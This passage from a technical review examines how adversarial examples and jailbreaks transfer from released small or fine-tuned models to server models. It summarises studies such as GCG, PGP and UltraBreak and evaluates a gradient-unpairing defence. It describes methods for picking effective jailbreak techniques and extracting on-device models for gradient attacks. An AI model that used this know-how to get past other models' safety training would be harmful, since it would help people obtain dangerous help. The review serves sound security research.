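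Much of the disagreement comes from how coarse the rounding was. Rounding to one or two bits allows only two or four different values, which can change what a network computes. The 8-bit copies that Hong and colleagues tested allow 256 values, and rounding to 8 bits usually changes the computation very little.

The direction of transfer also matters. *David and Goliath* (2024) tested adversarial examples made on full-precision models against 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and found that success depended heavily on the combination of attack and model. The accuracy of the 8-bit models held steady as the changes to the image grew, then dropped once the changes passed a threshold, because rounding erases a small change but can magnify a larger one.

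An attacker targeting a server model works in the opposite direction, from the rounded copy to the full-precision original, which has no rounding to erase the change. Transfer seems to be easier in this direction. For ShallowConvNet, Rehman and Shafique measured 0.996 from the 8-bit copy to the original and 0.979 from the original to the copy. Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022), in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, found the same asymmetry in vision transformers, which are image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. However, they could not calculate gradients on the quantized versions and relied on cruder attacks, such as adding random black and white pixels, so their result is weaker evidence about PGD.

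Even a model and its near-identical copy disagree on some inputs. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, compared full-precision ImageNet classifiers with their 8-bit quantized versions. Accuracy differed by only about two points, but one model was right and the other wrong on 6.3% to 8.1% of images. They used these differences to design an attack that fools the quantized model while the original still answers correctly. With access to both models, the attack succeeded on 92% to 97% of images.

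Hao and colleagues designed their attack to evade a company that checks suspicious images against the original model. This should not reassure a company worried about its server model, because an attacker who wants both models to fail can use ordinary PGD. In their tests, PGD examples made on a quantized ResNet50 also fooled the original.

### Distilled models as surrogates

Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, used distillation to build a better surrogate. They trained a ResNet18 on the outputs of two larger CIFAR-10 models, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, and attacked a GoogLeNet that was not used in the training. PGD examples made on the student fooled the GoogLeNet 95% of the time. Examples made on the two teachers together fooled it 96% of the time, and those made on each teacher separately did so 93% and 91% of the time. Making 10,000 examples took 33 seconds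 on the student and 200 seconds on the pair of teachers.

These rates are not comparable with those of Hong and colleagues, because the changes to the images were much larger. Pradhan and colleagues allowed a typical change (the root mean square) of about 25 steps on the 255-step scale, while Hong and colleagues let no colour value change by more than 8 steps. The target was also unrelated to the student. The experiment shows that a small distilled network can be as good a surrogate as the large ones it learned from, but it doesn't measure the extra danger to the teacher.

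Developers often soften the teacher's scores during distillation with a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely labels count for more. Pradhan and colleagues found that raising it from 1 to 5 made the student's examples transfer less well, and they suggest that very soft scores blur the boundaries between categories. They did not test whether the same holds when the target is the teacher. If it does, a developer could reduce the risk slightly by choosing a higher temperature.

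Parekh and colleagues found that attacks made on an original vision transformer transferred very well to distilled versions. Attacks on a server model go the other way, from student to original. In that direction, a student whose layers also shared weights with one another was a better surrogate than one made by distillation alone. They attribute this to its greater robustness, because an example strong enough to fool a robust model may also fool others.

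### Tests on commercial services

Hong and colleagues also tried the attack on models produced by two commercial services. Amazon's SageMaker Edge, which prepares customers' models to run on devices, produced an on-device model functionally identical to the original, and attacks succeeded about 100% of the time. Two models that respond identically to every input have identical input gradients, so a customer who ships the device version in effect publishes the server model.

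The attack had to be adapted for AutoML, Google's service for building models without writing the training code, and the adapted version gained little. The on-device model may have been a poor guide to the server model, but two other obstacles, unrelated to how similar the models are, could also explain the result.

One obstacle is the file format. TensorFlow Lite, a common format for models on phones, contains the weights but offers no way to calculate gradients, which show how changes to the input would affect the output. The format omits this calculation because software that runs a model only needs to compute its answers.

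The other is integer rounding. Suppose a network rounds an intermediate value to the nearest tenth. Both 0.32 and 0.34 become 0.3, so moving from one to the other has no effect on later steps, and the slope is zero. At 0.35 the output jumps and the slope is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so one rounding step with a slope of zero makes the gradient zero, even though a larger change to the image would still affect the answer.

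Neither obstacle protects the server model from an attacker who can get around it. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) extracted 244 TensorFlow Lite models from Android apps and tried to convert them to a format that supports gradients. Existing tools converted only 16. Zhou and colleagues' automated method converted 92.6%, and the converted models nearly always gave almost the same outputs as the originals. Attacks on the on-device models then succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for earlier attacks that relied on similar models found elsewhere. The changes to the input were also a hundred times smaller.

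Researchers calculate gradients on a simulation of the model that treats each rounding step as if it had an ordinary slope. Rehman and Shafique tested such a simulation against real hardware by running their 8-bit models on a small Nvidia computer. The computer's predictions agreed with the simulation's for 95% to 98% of both ordinary and adversarial inputs.

An attacker can also train a substitute on the rounded model's outputs. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) did this with an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier of the kind used on microcontrollers. They sent it 50,000 images, recorded only the label it assigned to each, and trained a full-precision network to give the same labels. The substitute agreed with the 8-bit model on 82% to 84% of images, but adversarial examples made using the substitute reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best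 attack that queried the 8-bit model for its confidence scores reduced accuracy by only 19.7 points.

They attacked the small model itself, so their examples would have to transfer a second time to work on a server model. But someone who owns the phone can run those 50,000 queries for free, without leaving a trace on the company's servers. The weak AutoML result therefore shows that one adapted attack achieved little in 2022, but it does not establish that the exported model was unlike the one on the server.

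## Whether jailbreaks carry over from small language models to large ones

An attacker can change the colours of a picture by tiny amounts, but can't do the same to text, because a language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. The attacker can still use gradients to find token swaps that might make a harmful answer more likely, but has to test them on the surrogate. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured part of the resulting loss in success rate. They allowed their search to use values between tokens, then rounded the result to the nearest real tokens, which lowered the success rate from 37.1% to 30.3% on average.

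Many jailbreaks need no gradients. An attacker can wrap a harmful request in a story, encode it or bury it in technical language, and people have published dozens of such techniques. A released model could help an attacker write new jailbreaks or test known ones with little effort. Both uses depend on the same prompts working on both the small model and the server model.

### Measuring jailbreaks and model similarity

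Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks carry over between models, using 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer from 0 (a refusal, or nothing useful) to 1 (full help with the harmful request).

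They summarised the ten scores in two ways:

strength = (score₁ + … + score₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of the ten scores

A prompt that gets nine refusals and one answer scoring 0.9 has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Success matters to an attacker who can keep trying, since they need only one good answer. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1, so a test that collected one answer per prompt could have classed such a prompt as either effective or ineffective.

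To measure how alike two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations, which are its nearest neighbours in that model. The similarity of two models is

neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in at least one

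If the two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, there are 140 different neighbours in total, so the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two random sets of neighbours would share about one in a hundred.

This measure avoids the problems that made raw activations a poor predictor for image classifiers, because it depends only on which prompts lie close together, not on how each model arranges its units.

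### Similarity and transfer across 20 models

Angell and colleagues then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They counted a prompt as successful if its highest score was at least 0.5. They measured prediction with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. The AUROC is 0.5 when strength on the source does not predict success on the target, and 1 when every prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than every prompt that failed.

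They calculated this for all 380 combinations of source and target and averaged the two directions for each pair of models. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so high similarity looks sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. That subset has only six models, which form 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas, so it is weak evidence about larger scales.

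"Strong transfer" here means a good ranking of the prompts, not a high success rate. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, the AUROC could still be 1, as long as those ten were the strongest on the source. The AUROC therefore isn't comparable to the fooling rates for image classifiers. A good ranking is still useful against a server that bans users after a few failed attempts, because the attacker knows which prompts to send first. Averaging the two directions also hides any difference between small-to-large and large-to-small transfer.

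Models with similar activations probably also had similar safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. Either similarity could explain why jailbreaks carry over between them, so Angell and colleagues tried changing the similarity of activations directly.

### Distilling the target into the surrogate

The researchers took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair, the student, to imitate the other, the target. The student learned from the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Because further training can weaken a model's refusals, the researchers also added to the training data 5,120 refusals that the student had written in response to harmful requests. The target never received a harmful request during this process, so an attacker who did the same to a commercial service would look like an ordinary customer with heavy usage.

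Similarity rose sharply early in the training and then levelled off. The largest gain came from training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on answers from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, which raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. The share of neighbours the two models had in common rose from about 44% to about 59%. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by between 0.10 and 0.12.

Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the target, for all three pairs and at every level of strength that Angell and colleagues tried. This held for both the fixed set of 10,329 prompts and new jailbreaks that they created with a gradient-based search on the student.

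The added refusals might explain some of the gain. A student trained to refuse may be jailbroken only by stronger prompts, and those might work better on any target, whether or not the student resembles it. Training a second student on an unrelated model's answers, with the same refusals, would show how much of the gain comes from imitating the target. The experiment also covered only three pairs, with one pass through the data and one kind of new attack.

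Distillation between models in the same family had almost no effect on how similar they were. Angell and colleagues give the example of training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. They suggest that a small model can match a large one's representations only so closely, and that models in the same family are often already near this limit because developers distil the small model from a bigger one or train both on the same data.

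A developer who releases a smaller version of its server model may have already done the distillation that an attacker would otherwise have to do. Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, is a clear example. However, a similarity that doesn't change could be moderate as easily as high, and similarity values above 0.5 were rare across all the models studied.

### Choosing known jailbreaks on a smaller sibling

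*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with no special skill choosing among 70 published jailbreak techniques. The attacker starts by picking techniques at random. After each attempt, an algorithm raises the probability of picking that technique again if it worked and lowers it if it failed. After about 9,000 requests, the probabilities favour the most effective techniques. The attacker can learn these probabilities on one model and use them on another.

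The table shows how often the attack succeeded against Gemma-3-27B, depending on where the attacker had learned the probabilities.

| Model used for learning | Success on Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B itself | about 89% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87% |
| Gemma-3-4B | about 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88% |

A model about a seventh of the target's size was therefore nearly as good a guide as the target itself. But these high rates are due in large part to the requests, many of which use technical language that obscures their purpose. Without a jailbreak, the 15 models in the study gave harmful answers to an average of about 44% of the requests. The best single technique raised that average to 73%.

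The Llama row matters most for a developer deciding whether to release a small model. Llama-3.3-70B comes from another company, but it was at least as good a guide to how jailbreaks would do on Gemma-3-27B as the smaller Gemmas were. At least for this purpose, an attacker who could already download Llama would have gained nothing from the release of the smaller Gemmas. An attacker doesn't need a related model to find techniques that work on most models.

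A surrogate from the target's own family could be more useful when that family has unusual weaknesses. The techniques that worked best on OpenAI's gpt-oss models differed from those that worked best on other models. One of the strongest techniques overall succeeded on only 6% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, whereas an attacker who learned on that model directly reached 49%. An attacker who learned on an unrelated surrogate would presumably have chosen the wrong techniques.

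Gemma-3-27B was the judge in this study, so it graded its own answers in the table above. It agreed with existing labels on 94.7% of a validation set, which is good, but its remaining errors could easily exceed the gap between 87% and 89%.

### From a public model to its fine-tuned descendants

Some companies build their server model by fine-tuning a public model on private data. An attacker can then use the public model as the released model, even though a different company released it.

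In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreaks carry over from public models to versions fine-tuned from them. They took eight public chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one on five tasks, including general instructions, programming and school mathematics. The attacker had the public model's weights but could not query the fine-tuned versions. The score was the share of 100 harmful requests for which the same prompt worked on both the public model and its fine-tuned version.

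The researchers began with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used method that searches for text to append to a request. They then developed their own attack, probe-guided projection (PGP). In PGP, the attacker fine-tunes copies of the public model on tasks they choose and checks which jailbreaks still work on them. The attacker then trains simple classifiers to identify these jailbreaks from the public model's activations, and uses the classifiers to guide the search for new ones. For models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, the classifiers were at least about 75% accurate in the later layers, even for a fine-tuned model not included in their training data.

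The table gives averages over the five descendants of each model.

| Public model | GCG prepared on the public model | GCG run directly on the descendant | PGP prepared on the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
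| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

With GCG, the transferred attack succeeded between a third and a little over half as often as the direct attack. Transfer worked much better against quantized and pruned CIFAR-10 classifiers, where transferred examples were as effective as direct ones.

PGP beat the direct GCG attack on the descendants of all eight models. An attack made with the target's own weights is close to the worst an attacker can do to an image classifier, but not to a language model, because searching through text is so difficult that a better search on a related model can outdo a poor search on the target itself. A developer who measures only how well GCG transfers may therefore badly underestimate the risk.

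Part of PGP's advantage comes from its search method, which evolves a population of prompts instead of following gradients. To isolate the effect of PGP's guidance about which jailbreaks survive fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues also ran PGP with a gradient-based search like GCG's. This version succeeded 52% to 65% of the time on the descendants of Llama-2-7B, compared with 21% to 27% for GCG, so the guidance at least doubled the success rate.

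Other changes to the descendants made little difference. Storing them at 8 or 4 bits raised or lowered the success rate by a few points. Further training on human preferences, which developers use to improve a model's behaviour, lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points.

The PGP attack usually worked best when its prompts were made on the target's own ancestor. Prompts made on an unrelated public model often still succeeded more than 60% of the time, although those made on Llama-2-13B averaged only about 37% on other models' descendants. In one case, prompts made on Qwen-7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own.

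Each derived model was the same size as the original and shared most of its learned structure. These results therefore apply best to a company that serves a fine-tuned copy of a public model. They provide little evidence about whether jailbreaks carry over from a phone-sized model to a server model many times larger.

### Attacks on closed models

Transfer to closed commercial models has been much weaker. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, an attack on models that accept pictures along with text. It produces one picture meant to make a model comply with any harmful request that accompanies it. Unlike an adversarial example, the picture doesn't have to resemble an original, so the attacker can change it as much as they like.

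They prepared the picture using a single surrogate model, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. On five other open models, the picture raised the average success rate from 41% to 71% on one set of requests and from 6% to 52% on another. The results on commercial models follow.

| Target | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
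| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The rates without an attack are high partly because Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests when testing commercial models. The average rate for the small commercial models in the first three rows rose from 20% to 32%. GPT-5's rate hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers with the picture than without it.

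The samples appear to be small, probably about 50 requests per test, since nearly all the percentages for commercial models are multiples of two. If so, the change for GPT-5 amounts to one request and the ten-point fall for Claude to five, and chance could easily produce either. The combined rise for the three small models is probably real. For the two larger models, the data rule out a dramatic effect but not a modest one.

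Wu and colleagues prepared text-only jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B, one for each of 169 combinations of topic, setting and technique, and sent them to other models. Averaged over two versions of the attack, the success rate was 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was between 41% and 61% on open models from several families.

Some of that success did not come from the surrogate. On the open models, between 16% and 35% of the prompts already worked before Wu and colleagues optimised them. The 20.8% for Claude is therefore an upper limit on the surrogate's contribution, which could be much smaller.

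### Overfitting to the surrogate

Both studies also found that an attack can fit the surrogate too closely. Wu and colleagues had two versions of their attack. The first searched for prompts that worked reliably on the surrogate, and the second for prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance, where a small change could alter the outcome. The second version did worse on the surrogate (58.0% against 64.5% on their own set of prompts) but transferred better to every target.

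Cui and colleagues observed the same trade-off with pictures. Their attack, UltraBreak, rotates, resizes and smooths the picture during the search, which makes the attacker's task harder. These restrictions lowered the picture's success rate on the surrogate from 90% to 82% of requests, but raised its average success rate on four other open models from 52% to 72%.

These findings seem to conflict with Angell and colleagues' conclusion that stronger jailbreaks transfer better, but the difference may come from how the prompts were made. Angell and colleagues mostly compared existing prompts that nobody had fitted to the source model. Among those prompts, strength is a sign that the technique is generally effective. A search for the strongest prompt against one model can also find prompts that exploit that model's quirks, which the target may not share.

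### Why the closed models held up better

Cui and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the size of these models, which they assume are at least ten times larger than the surrogate. In their tests with surrogates of 2 and 7 billion parameters and targets of 3, 7 and 32 billion, transfer generally improved with larger surrogates and worsened with larger targets. But Shukla and colleagues lost only about seven points when they used a 4-billion-parameter model to choose techniques for a 27-billion-parameter one. Size may matter less for choosing among known techniques than for creating a picture or a string of tokens from scratch, because creating one depends on finer details of the surrogate.

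When Wu and colleagues attacked open models directly, larger models weren't consistently harder to jailbreak. The success rate peaked at 14 billion parameters in one family, 9 billion in another and 12 billion in a third, and was lower for both smaller and larger models.

The closed models also came from different developers than the surrogates, but model family made little difference among the open models. Optimising the prompts gained Wu and colleagues' attack 23 and 25 points on two other Qwen models, and 20 to 28 points on models from Meta, Google, Mistral and 01.AI. Shukla and colleagues' result with Llama and Gemma is consistent with this. Tan and colleagues did find an advantage for related models, but those models were direct descendants.

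The studies are hard to compare because they score jailbreaks differently. The five studies used four different judges between them, and Angell and colleagues warn that weak judges often count an answer as a successful jailbreak when it contains nothing harmful. The number of attempts matters even more. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, so it could count as a success in Angell and colleagues' study but a failure in one that collects a single answer. However, scoring can't explain the gap between open and closed models in Wu and colleagues' study, because they judged both in the same way.

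Commercial services may also run filters that check requests and answers separately from the model. A filter can stop an attack even if the model itself would have complied. Shukla and colleagues may have encountered this when they learned on Llama-3.1-8B which techniques to apply, then tried them on xAI's Grok. They succeeded on 21% of requests, but the rate varied considerably with the settings and even the time of day. A model's weights don't change over the day, so something else in the service was affecting the results.

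Filters don't fully explain the results, because the three small commercial models that Cui and colleagues tested also run behind their developers' services, and UltraBreak still raised the attack success rates on them. To the extent that filters do explain the results, they help a developer who releases a small model, since an attacker can't use that model to practice against a filter that exists only on the server. Wu and colleagues also list model size and better safety training in the larger models as possible reasons, and say their experiments can't separate the three.

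### From an open model to the same developer's closed model

None of these experiments tested whether jailbreaks found on a developer's open model also work on the same developer's closed model, for example from Gemma to Gemini or from gpt-oss to a served GPT model. This case matters most for a release decision. The closest existing results are for transfer between related open models, which is often strong, and transfer to unrelated closed models, which is weak.

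A fair test would compare two surrogates of similar quality, one from the target's developer and one from another developer. The difference between their attack success rates would measure how much the developer's own release helps an attacker who already has access to other companies' open models.

Researchers could now run something close to this test on Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark, because Meta has published weights for both. They could prepare jailbreaks on Glimmer and on an unrelated open model of about 30 billion parameters, then try both sets on Spark. They could run Spark on their own hardware without filters and measure its similarity to each surrogate directly. Spark has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer, a much wider gap than between the Gemma models. The published Spark has extra safety training, so its refusals may differ from those of the version Meta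 serves, but the test would still show whether a distilled model gives an attacker any advantage across a gap of that size.

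## Fine-tuning the released model to be unlike the server model

In the measurements on image classifiers, a released model helped the attacker more when its input gradients resembled the server model's. Hong and colleagues therefore designed similarity-unpairing, a defence that reduces this resemblance. The developer leaves the server model unchanged and fine-tunes the model it plans to release, or the copy from which it will make that model, so that its gradients become less similar to the server model's but it still classifies images correctly.

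### The training loss

For an image x with the correct label y, the developer minimises

loss = L_CE(r(x), y) + β · cos(hᵣ(x), hₛ(x))

Here r is the released model. L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. hᵣ and hₛ are the same measurement taken on the released and server models. For this measurement, Hong and colleagues tried outputs, activations and input gradients. The weight β sets how much importance the developer gives to making the released model different from the server model, relative to making it classify correctly.

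Lowering the cosine from 1 to 0 reduces the loss by the weight β, so training can accept a rise in cross-entropy of up to β in exchange. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, which is a cross-entropy of about 0.11. If lowering that probability were the only way to make the gradients perpendicular, training could lower it to about 0.33 with a weight of 1 and almost to zero with a weight of 10.

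The developer hopes that training can make the released model unlike the server model without reducing its accuracy. Accuracy depends on the answers a model gives to ordinary images, and a model can give the same answers while responding differently to small changes in the pixels. A picture has thousands of colour values, so the released model's gradient can point away from the server model's in many directions.

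### One training step

Suppose the developer penalises input gradients and the next training image is a photograph of a cat. The developer runs the photograph through the server model, calculates the loss for the label "cat" and backpropagates to the pixels, which gives the server's gradient gₛ. This gradient stays fixed during the step because the server model's weights don't change. They then calculate the released model's gradient gᵣ for the photograph in the same way.

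If the released model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.95, the loss at a weight of 1 is 0.11 + 0.95, or 1.06. The software calculates how a small change in each of the released model's weights would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It averages over a batch of images at each step and repeats the step many times.

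Ordinary training needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Here, part of the loss is built from gᵣ, which is itself a gradient with respect to the pixels, so the software has to differentiate a second time to find how a weight affects that part.

For example, a model with one weight w and one input x might have the loss (wx − 1)². The slope of the loss with respect to x is 2w(wx − 1), which equals 4 when w is 2 and x is 1. The penalty depends on this slope, so training uses the slope's derivative with respect to w, which is 4wx − 2, or 6 at these values. Raising w by 0.01 should therefore raise the slope by about 0.06, and the exact new slope is 4.0602.

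The software records the backpropagation that produced gᵣ as a further series of operations, then backpropagates through that record. It therefore never builds a complete table of how each of a ResNet50's roughly 25 million weights affects each of the 3,072 slopes, which would have about 77 billion entries. The process still takes more time and memory than ordinary fine-tuning. The versions that penalise outputs or activations need only one round of differentiation, because the model computes those values directly from the image.

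### Choosing the measurement and the weight

Hong and colleagues chose the penalty weight using CIFAR-10. For a copy of the server model, penalising input gradients with a weight of 1 cut the RFR from 1.00 to 0.09 and the fooling rate from 100% to 15%, while the copy's accuracy stayed at 91%. If white-box examples reduce the server model's accuracy from 91% to nearly zero, an RFR of 0.09 means transferred examples reduce it only to about 83%.

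The fooling rate of 15% is lower than the 28% that attackers achieved without a released model. An attacker would do better to ignore this copy, so releasing it doesn't make the server model more vulnerable. P-RGF is supposed to rely less on a poor prior, but it estimates the prior's quality from a few noisy slope measurements, so it may have wasted queries on a direction that only looked useful.

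A weight of 10 reduced both accuracy and protection. Accuracy fell to 72%, as one would expect when the cross-entropy hardly counts, and the RFR rose back to 0.86. One possible reason is that the penalty applies only to gradients at the training images, whereas PGD calculates most of its gradients at images it has already altered. With such a large weight, training may turn the model's gradient away from the server's at the training images but leave the gradients a few steps away useful to the attacker. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a larger weight will lower accuracy but increase protection. They have to attack the server model with each candidate and compare the results.

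Penalising outputs helped less than penalising input gradients, and penalising activations didn't help at all. With an output or activation penalty, training can easily lower the cosine similarity without making the released model less useful to an attacker.

The network can change its activations by rescaling its units. Suppose two units both have the value 1. If training multiplies the first unit's value by ten and divides its connections to the next layer by ten, the next layer receives the same signal. The cosine between the old activations (1, 1) and the new ones (10, 1) is only 0.77, but the model still computes the same function and has the same input gradients.

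For outputs, the problem depends on whether the developer compares raw scores or probabilities. A two-label classifier with raw scores of (4, 0) assigns the same probabilities as one with raw scores of (0, −4), because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The cosine between these raw scores is 0, so a penalty that compares them would treat two classifiers with identical probabilities as completely different.

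Probabilities don't allow that shortcut, but penalising similarity between the two models' probabilities conflicts with accuracy. Suppose the server model is certain of the correct label, and the released model also ranks it first, with probability p. The cosine between their probabilities is then at least √p. If the released model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the cosine can't fall below about 0.95. The released model can differ much from an accurate and confident server model only by becoming unsure or wrong.

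An input gradient offers neither way out. Rescaling the internal units leaves it unchanged, and shrinking it doesn't affect the cosine, which ignores length.

### Before, during or after compression

A developer can unpair the model before compression, after it, or during it by adding the penalty to the training. Hong and colleagues compared these options and found that the best one depends on how the developer makes the small model.

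With quantization, the developer can fine-tune a full-precision copy of the server model and then round the copy to 8 bits. Rounding should preserve most of the benefit, because it barely changed the gradients in Rehman and Shafique's EEG experiments.

Fine-tuning after quantization is awkward because the stored weights can take only certain values. If they run from −1 to 1 in 255 steps, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding usually erases an adjustment of 0.001. The developer has to keep a full-precision copy of the weights, adjust that copy and round it again.

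Joint training failed for quantization, probably because unpairing requires the software to differentiate twice. Quantization-aware training treats each rounding step as if it had an ordinary slope. This works well enough when the developer trains only for accuracy, because the software still measures the loss on the rounded network and the substitute slopes only have to produce a roughly useful change in the weights. With unpairing, the penalty itself is calculated from the substitute slopes, and the software then differentiates that penalty. Training can therefore lower the calculated cosine without much changing how the rounded network responds to its input.

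Joint training also failed for pruning, which involves no rounding. The two procedures probably interfere with each other. Pruning deletes the smallest weights while fine-tuning is still moving them, so each deletion disturbs the gradients that the penalty has just adjusted. Meanwhile, the remaining weights also have to make up for the lost accuracy. If the developer stops pruning once accuracy has fallen by a fixed amount, any accuracy lost to unpairing means that fewer weights can be deleted.

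Pruning and unpairing in separate stages avoids this interference. A developer can prune first, then fine-tune the remaining weights while holding the deleted ones at zero. They can also unpair first and then prune as usual, though pruning changes gradients more than 8-bit rounding does and may undo a little of the unpairing.

Distillation raises a different difficulty because it trains the student to agree with the teacher, which here is the server model. If the developer distils and unpairs the student at the same time, one part of the loss rewards matching the teacher's scores and another rewards having different gradients. The student can do both on a limited number of training images, but if it matched the teacher's scores on every possible image, it would also have the teacher's gradients. Better distillation therefore leaves the penalty less room to make the gradients differ.

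Unpairing before distillation means fine-tuning a copy of the teacher, then distilling the student from that copy. The student is trained only on the copy's scores for the training images, which should be nearly the same as the original teacher's because both models are accurate. Distillation may therefore transfer very little of what the fine-tuning changed.

The results for the distilled ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 fit this reasoning. In Hong and colleagues' table, joint training and unpairing before distillation both leave the server model more exposed than an ordinary distilled ResNet18 does, although their text describes joint training as effective for distillation. A developer has good reason to trust the measurements over the description and to fine-tune the student after distillation, when it is no longer being trained to match the teacher.

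Networks that a developer trains from scratch, such as MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet, are not compressed, so the developer can apply the penalty either from the start or after ordinary training. An untrained network's gradients are close to random and therefore nearly perpendicular to the server's, so the penalty has little effect at first and a larger one as the network learns the task.

With the once-for-all approach, a developer who unpairs each small network separately loses the advantage of not having to train it further. If they unpair the full network instead, its shared weights must produce accurate answers and gradients unlike the server model's in every small network that someone might cut from it.

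### Where the defence did little or backfired

The large improvement on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to ImageNet, where the fine-tuned quantized model still had a PGD RFR of 0.91 and the query attack succeeded on 97% of images. The server model's ordinary accuracy was 75.3%. If a white-box attack reduces this to nearly zero, examples made on the "unpaired" copy would reduce it to about 7%. The once-for-all network did no better, with an RFR of 0.98 and a fooling rate of 97%.

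Larger pictures make the developer's task harder. To make the released model's gradient no more useful to an attacker than ten random directions, the developer must bring the cosine between the two models' gradients below about 0.057 for a 32×32 picture, but below about 0.008 for a 224×224 picture. Picture size could explain why the query attack kept working on ImageNet, but not an RFR of 0.91, which suggests that the fine-tuning left the gradients largely aligned.

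The weight may be partly responsible. An ImageNet classifier with 75% accuracy usually has a much larger cross-entropy than a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy, so a weight of 1 has relatively less influence on training. But the CIFAR-10 results also show that a weight can be far too large, and a developer would have to search for a suitable value for every new task.

For two small networks, the defence helped the query attacker. The fooling rate with a distilled NASNet rose from 62% to 78% after unpairing. With SqueezeNet it rose from 67% to 73%, although Hong and colleagues describe that model as improved. With 1,000 images per test, the standard error on each difference is about two percentage points, so the choice of images is unlikely to account for either increase. But training the same network twice can give somewhat different results, and that variation could more easily account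 for the six-point rise than the sixteen-point one.

The penalty could produce such a result because the loss keeps falling after the cosine reaches zero, until the cosine is −1 and the two gradients point in opposite directions. P-RGF makes equally good use of an opposite gradient. If unpairing moved a model's cosine from 0.1 to −0.2, transferred examples would do less damage, but the prior would capture four times as much of the server's squared gradient.

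A copy of the server model starts with a cosine near 1 and has a long way to go before this becomes a problem. A network such as NASNet or SqueezeNet starts much lower and could overshoot easily. A developer could check by looking at the sign of the cosine after fine-tuning, and could penalise the square of the cosine instead:

loss = L_CE(r(x), y) + β · cos²(gᵣ, gₛ)

This version is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular, as a defence against query attacks requires. But its push weakens as the cosine approaches zero, so it might leave a small similarity.

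Another possible cause, besides overshooting, is the extra training. Unpairing trains the small network further on the server model's task, so a network that was still underperforming might learn the task better. A more accurate model tends to be a better surrogate, and the distilled NASNet had plenty of room to improve, with an accuracy of only 81.8% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the same network for the same number of steps without the penalty would show whether the extra training or the penalty was responsible.

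### How large the effect is

Hong and colleagues estimate in their abstract that unpairing increases a query attacker's work by a factor of 10 to 100, but in their introduction they give a factor of 2 to 10. They also write in the abstract that they evaluated the defence on all 19 models, but their tables and text cover about nine.

The larger estimate cannot hold for every model, because attacks were limited to 4,000 queries per image. With the undefended quantized copy on CIFAR-10, the attack needed 14 queries on average, so the recorded increase could be as large as 286-fold. With the distilled ResNet18, it already needed 752, so even a defence that stopped every attack could show only a 5.3-fold increase. With the NASNet trained from scratch, it already needed 1,486, which limited the increase to 2.7-fold.

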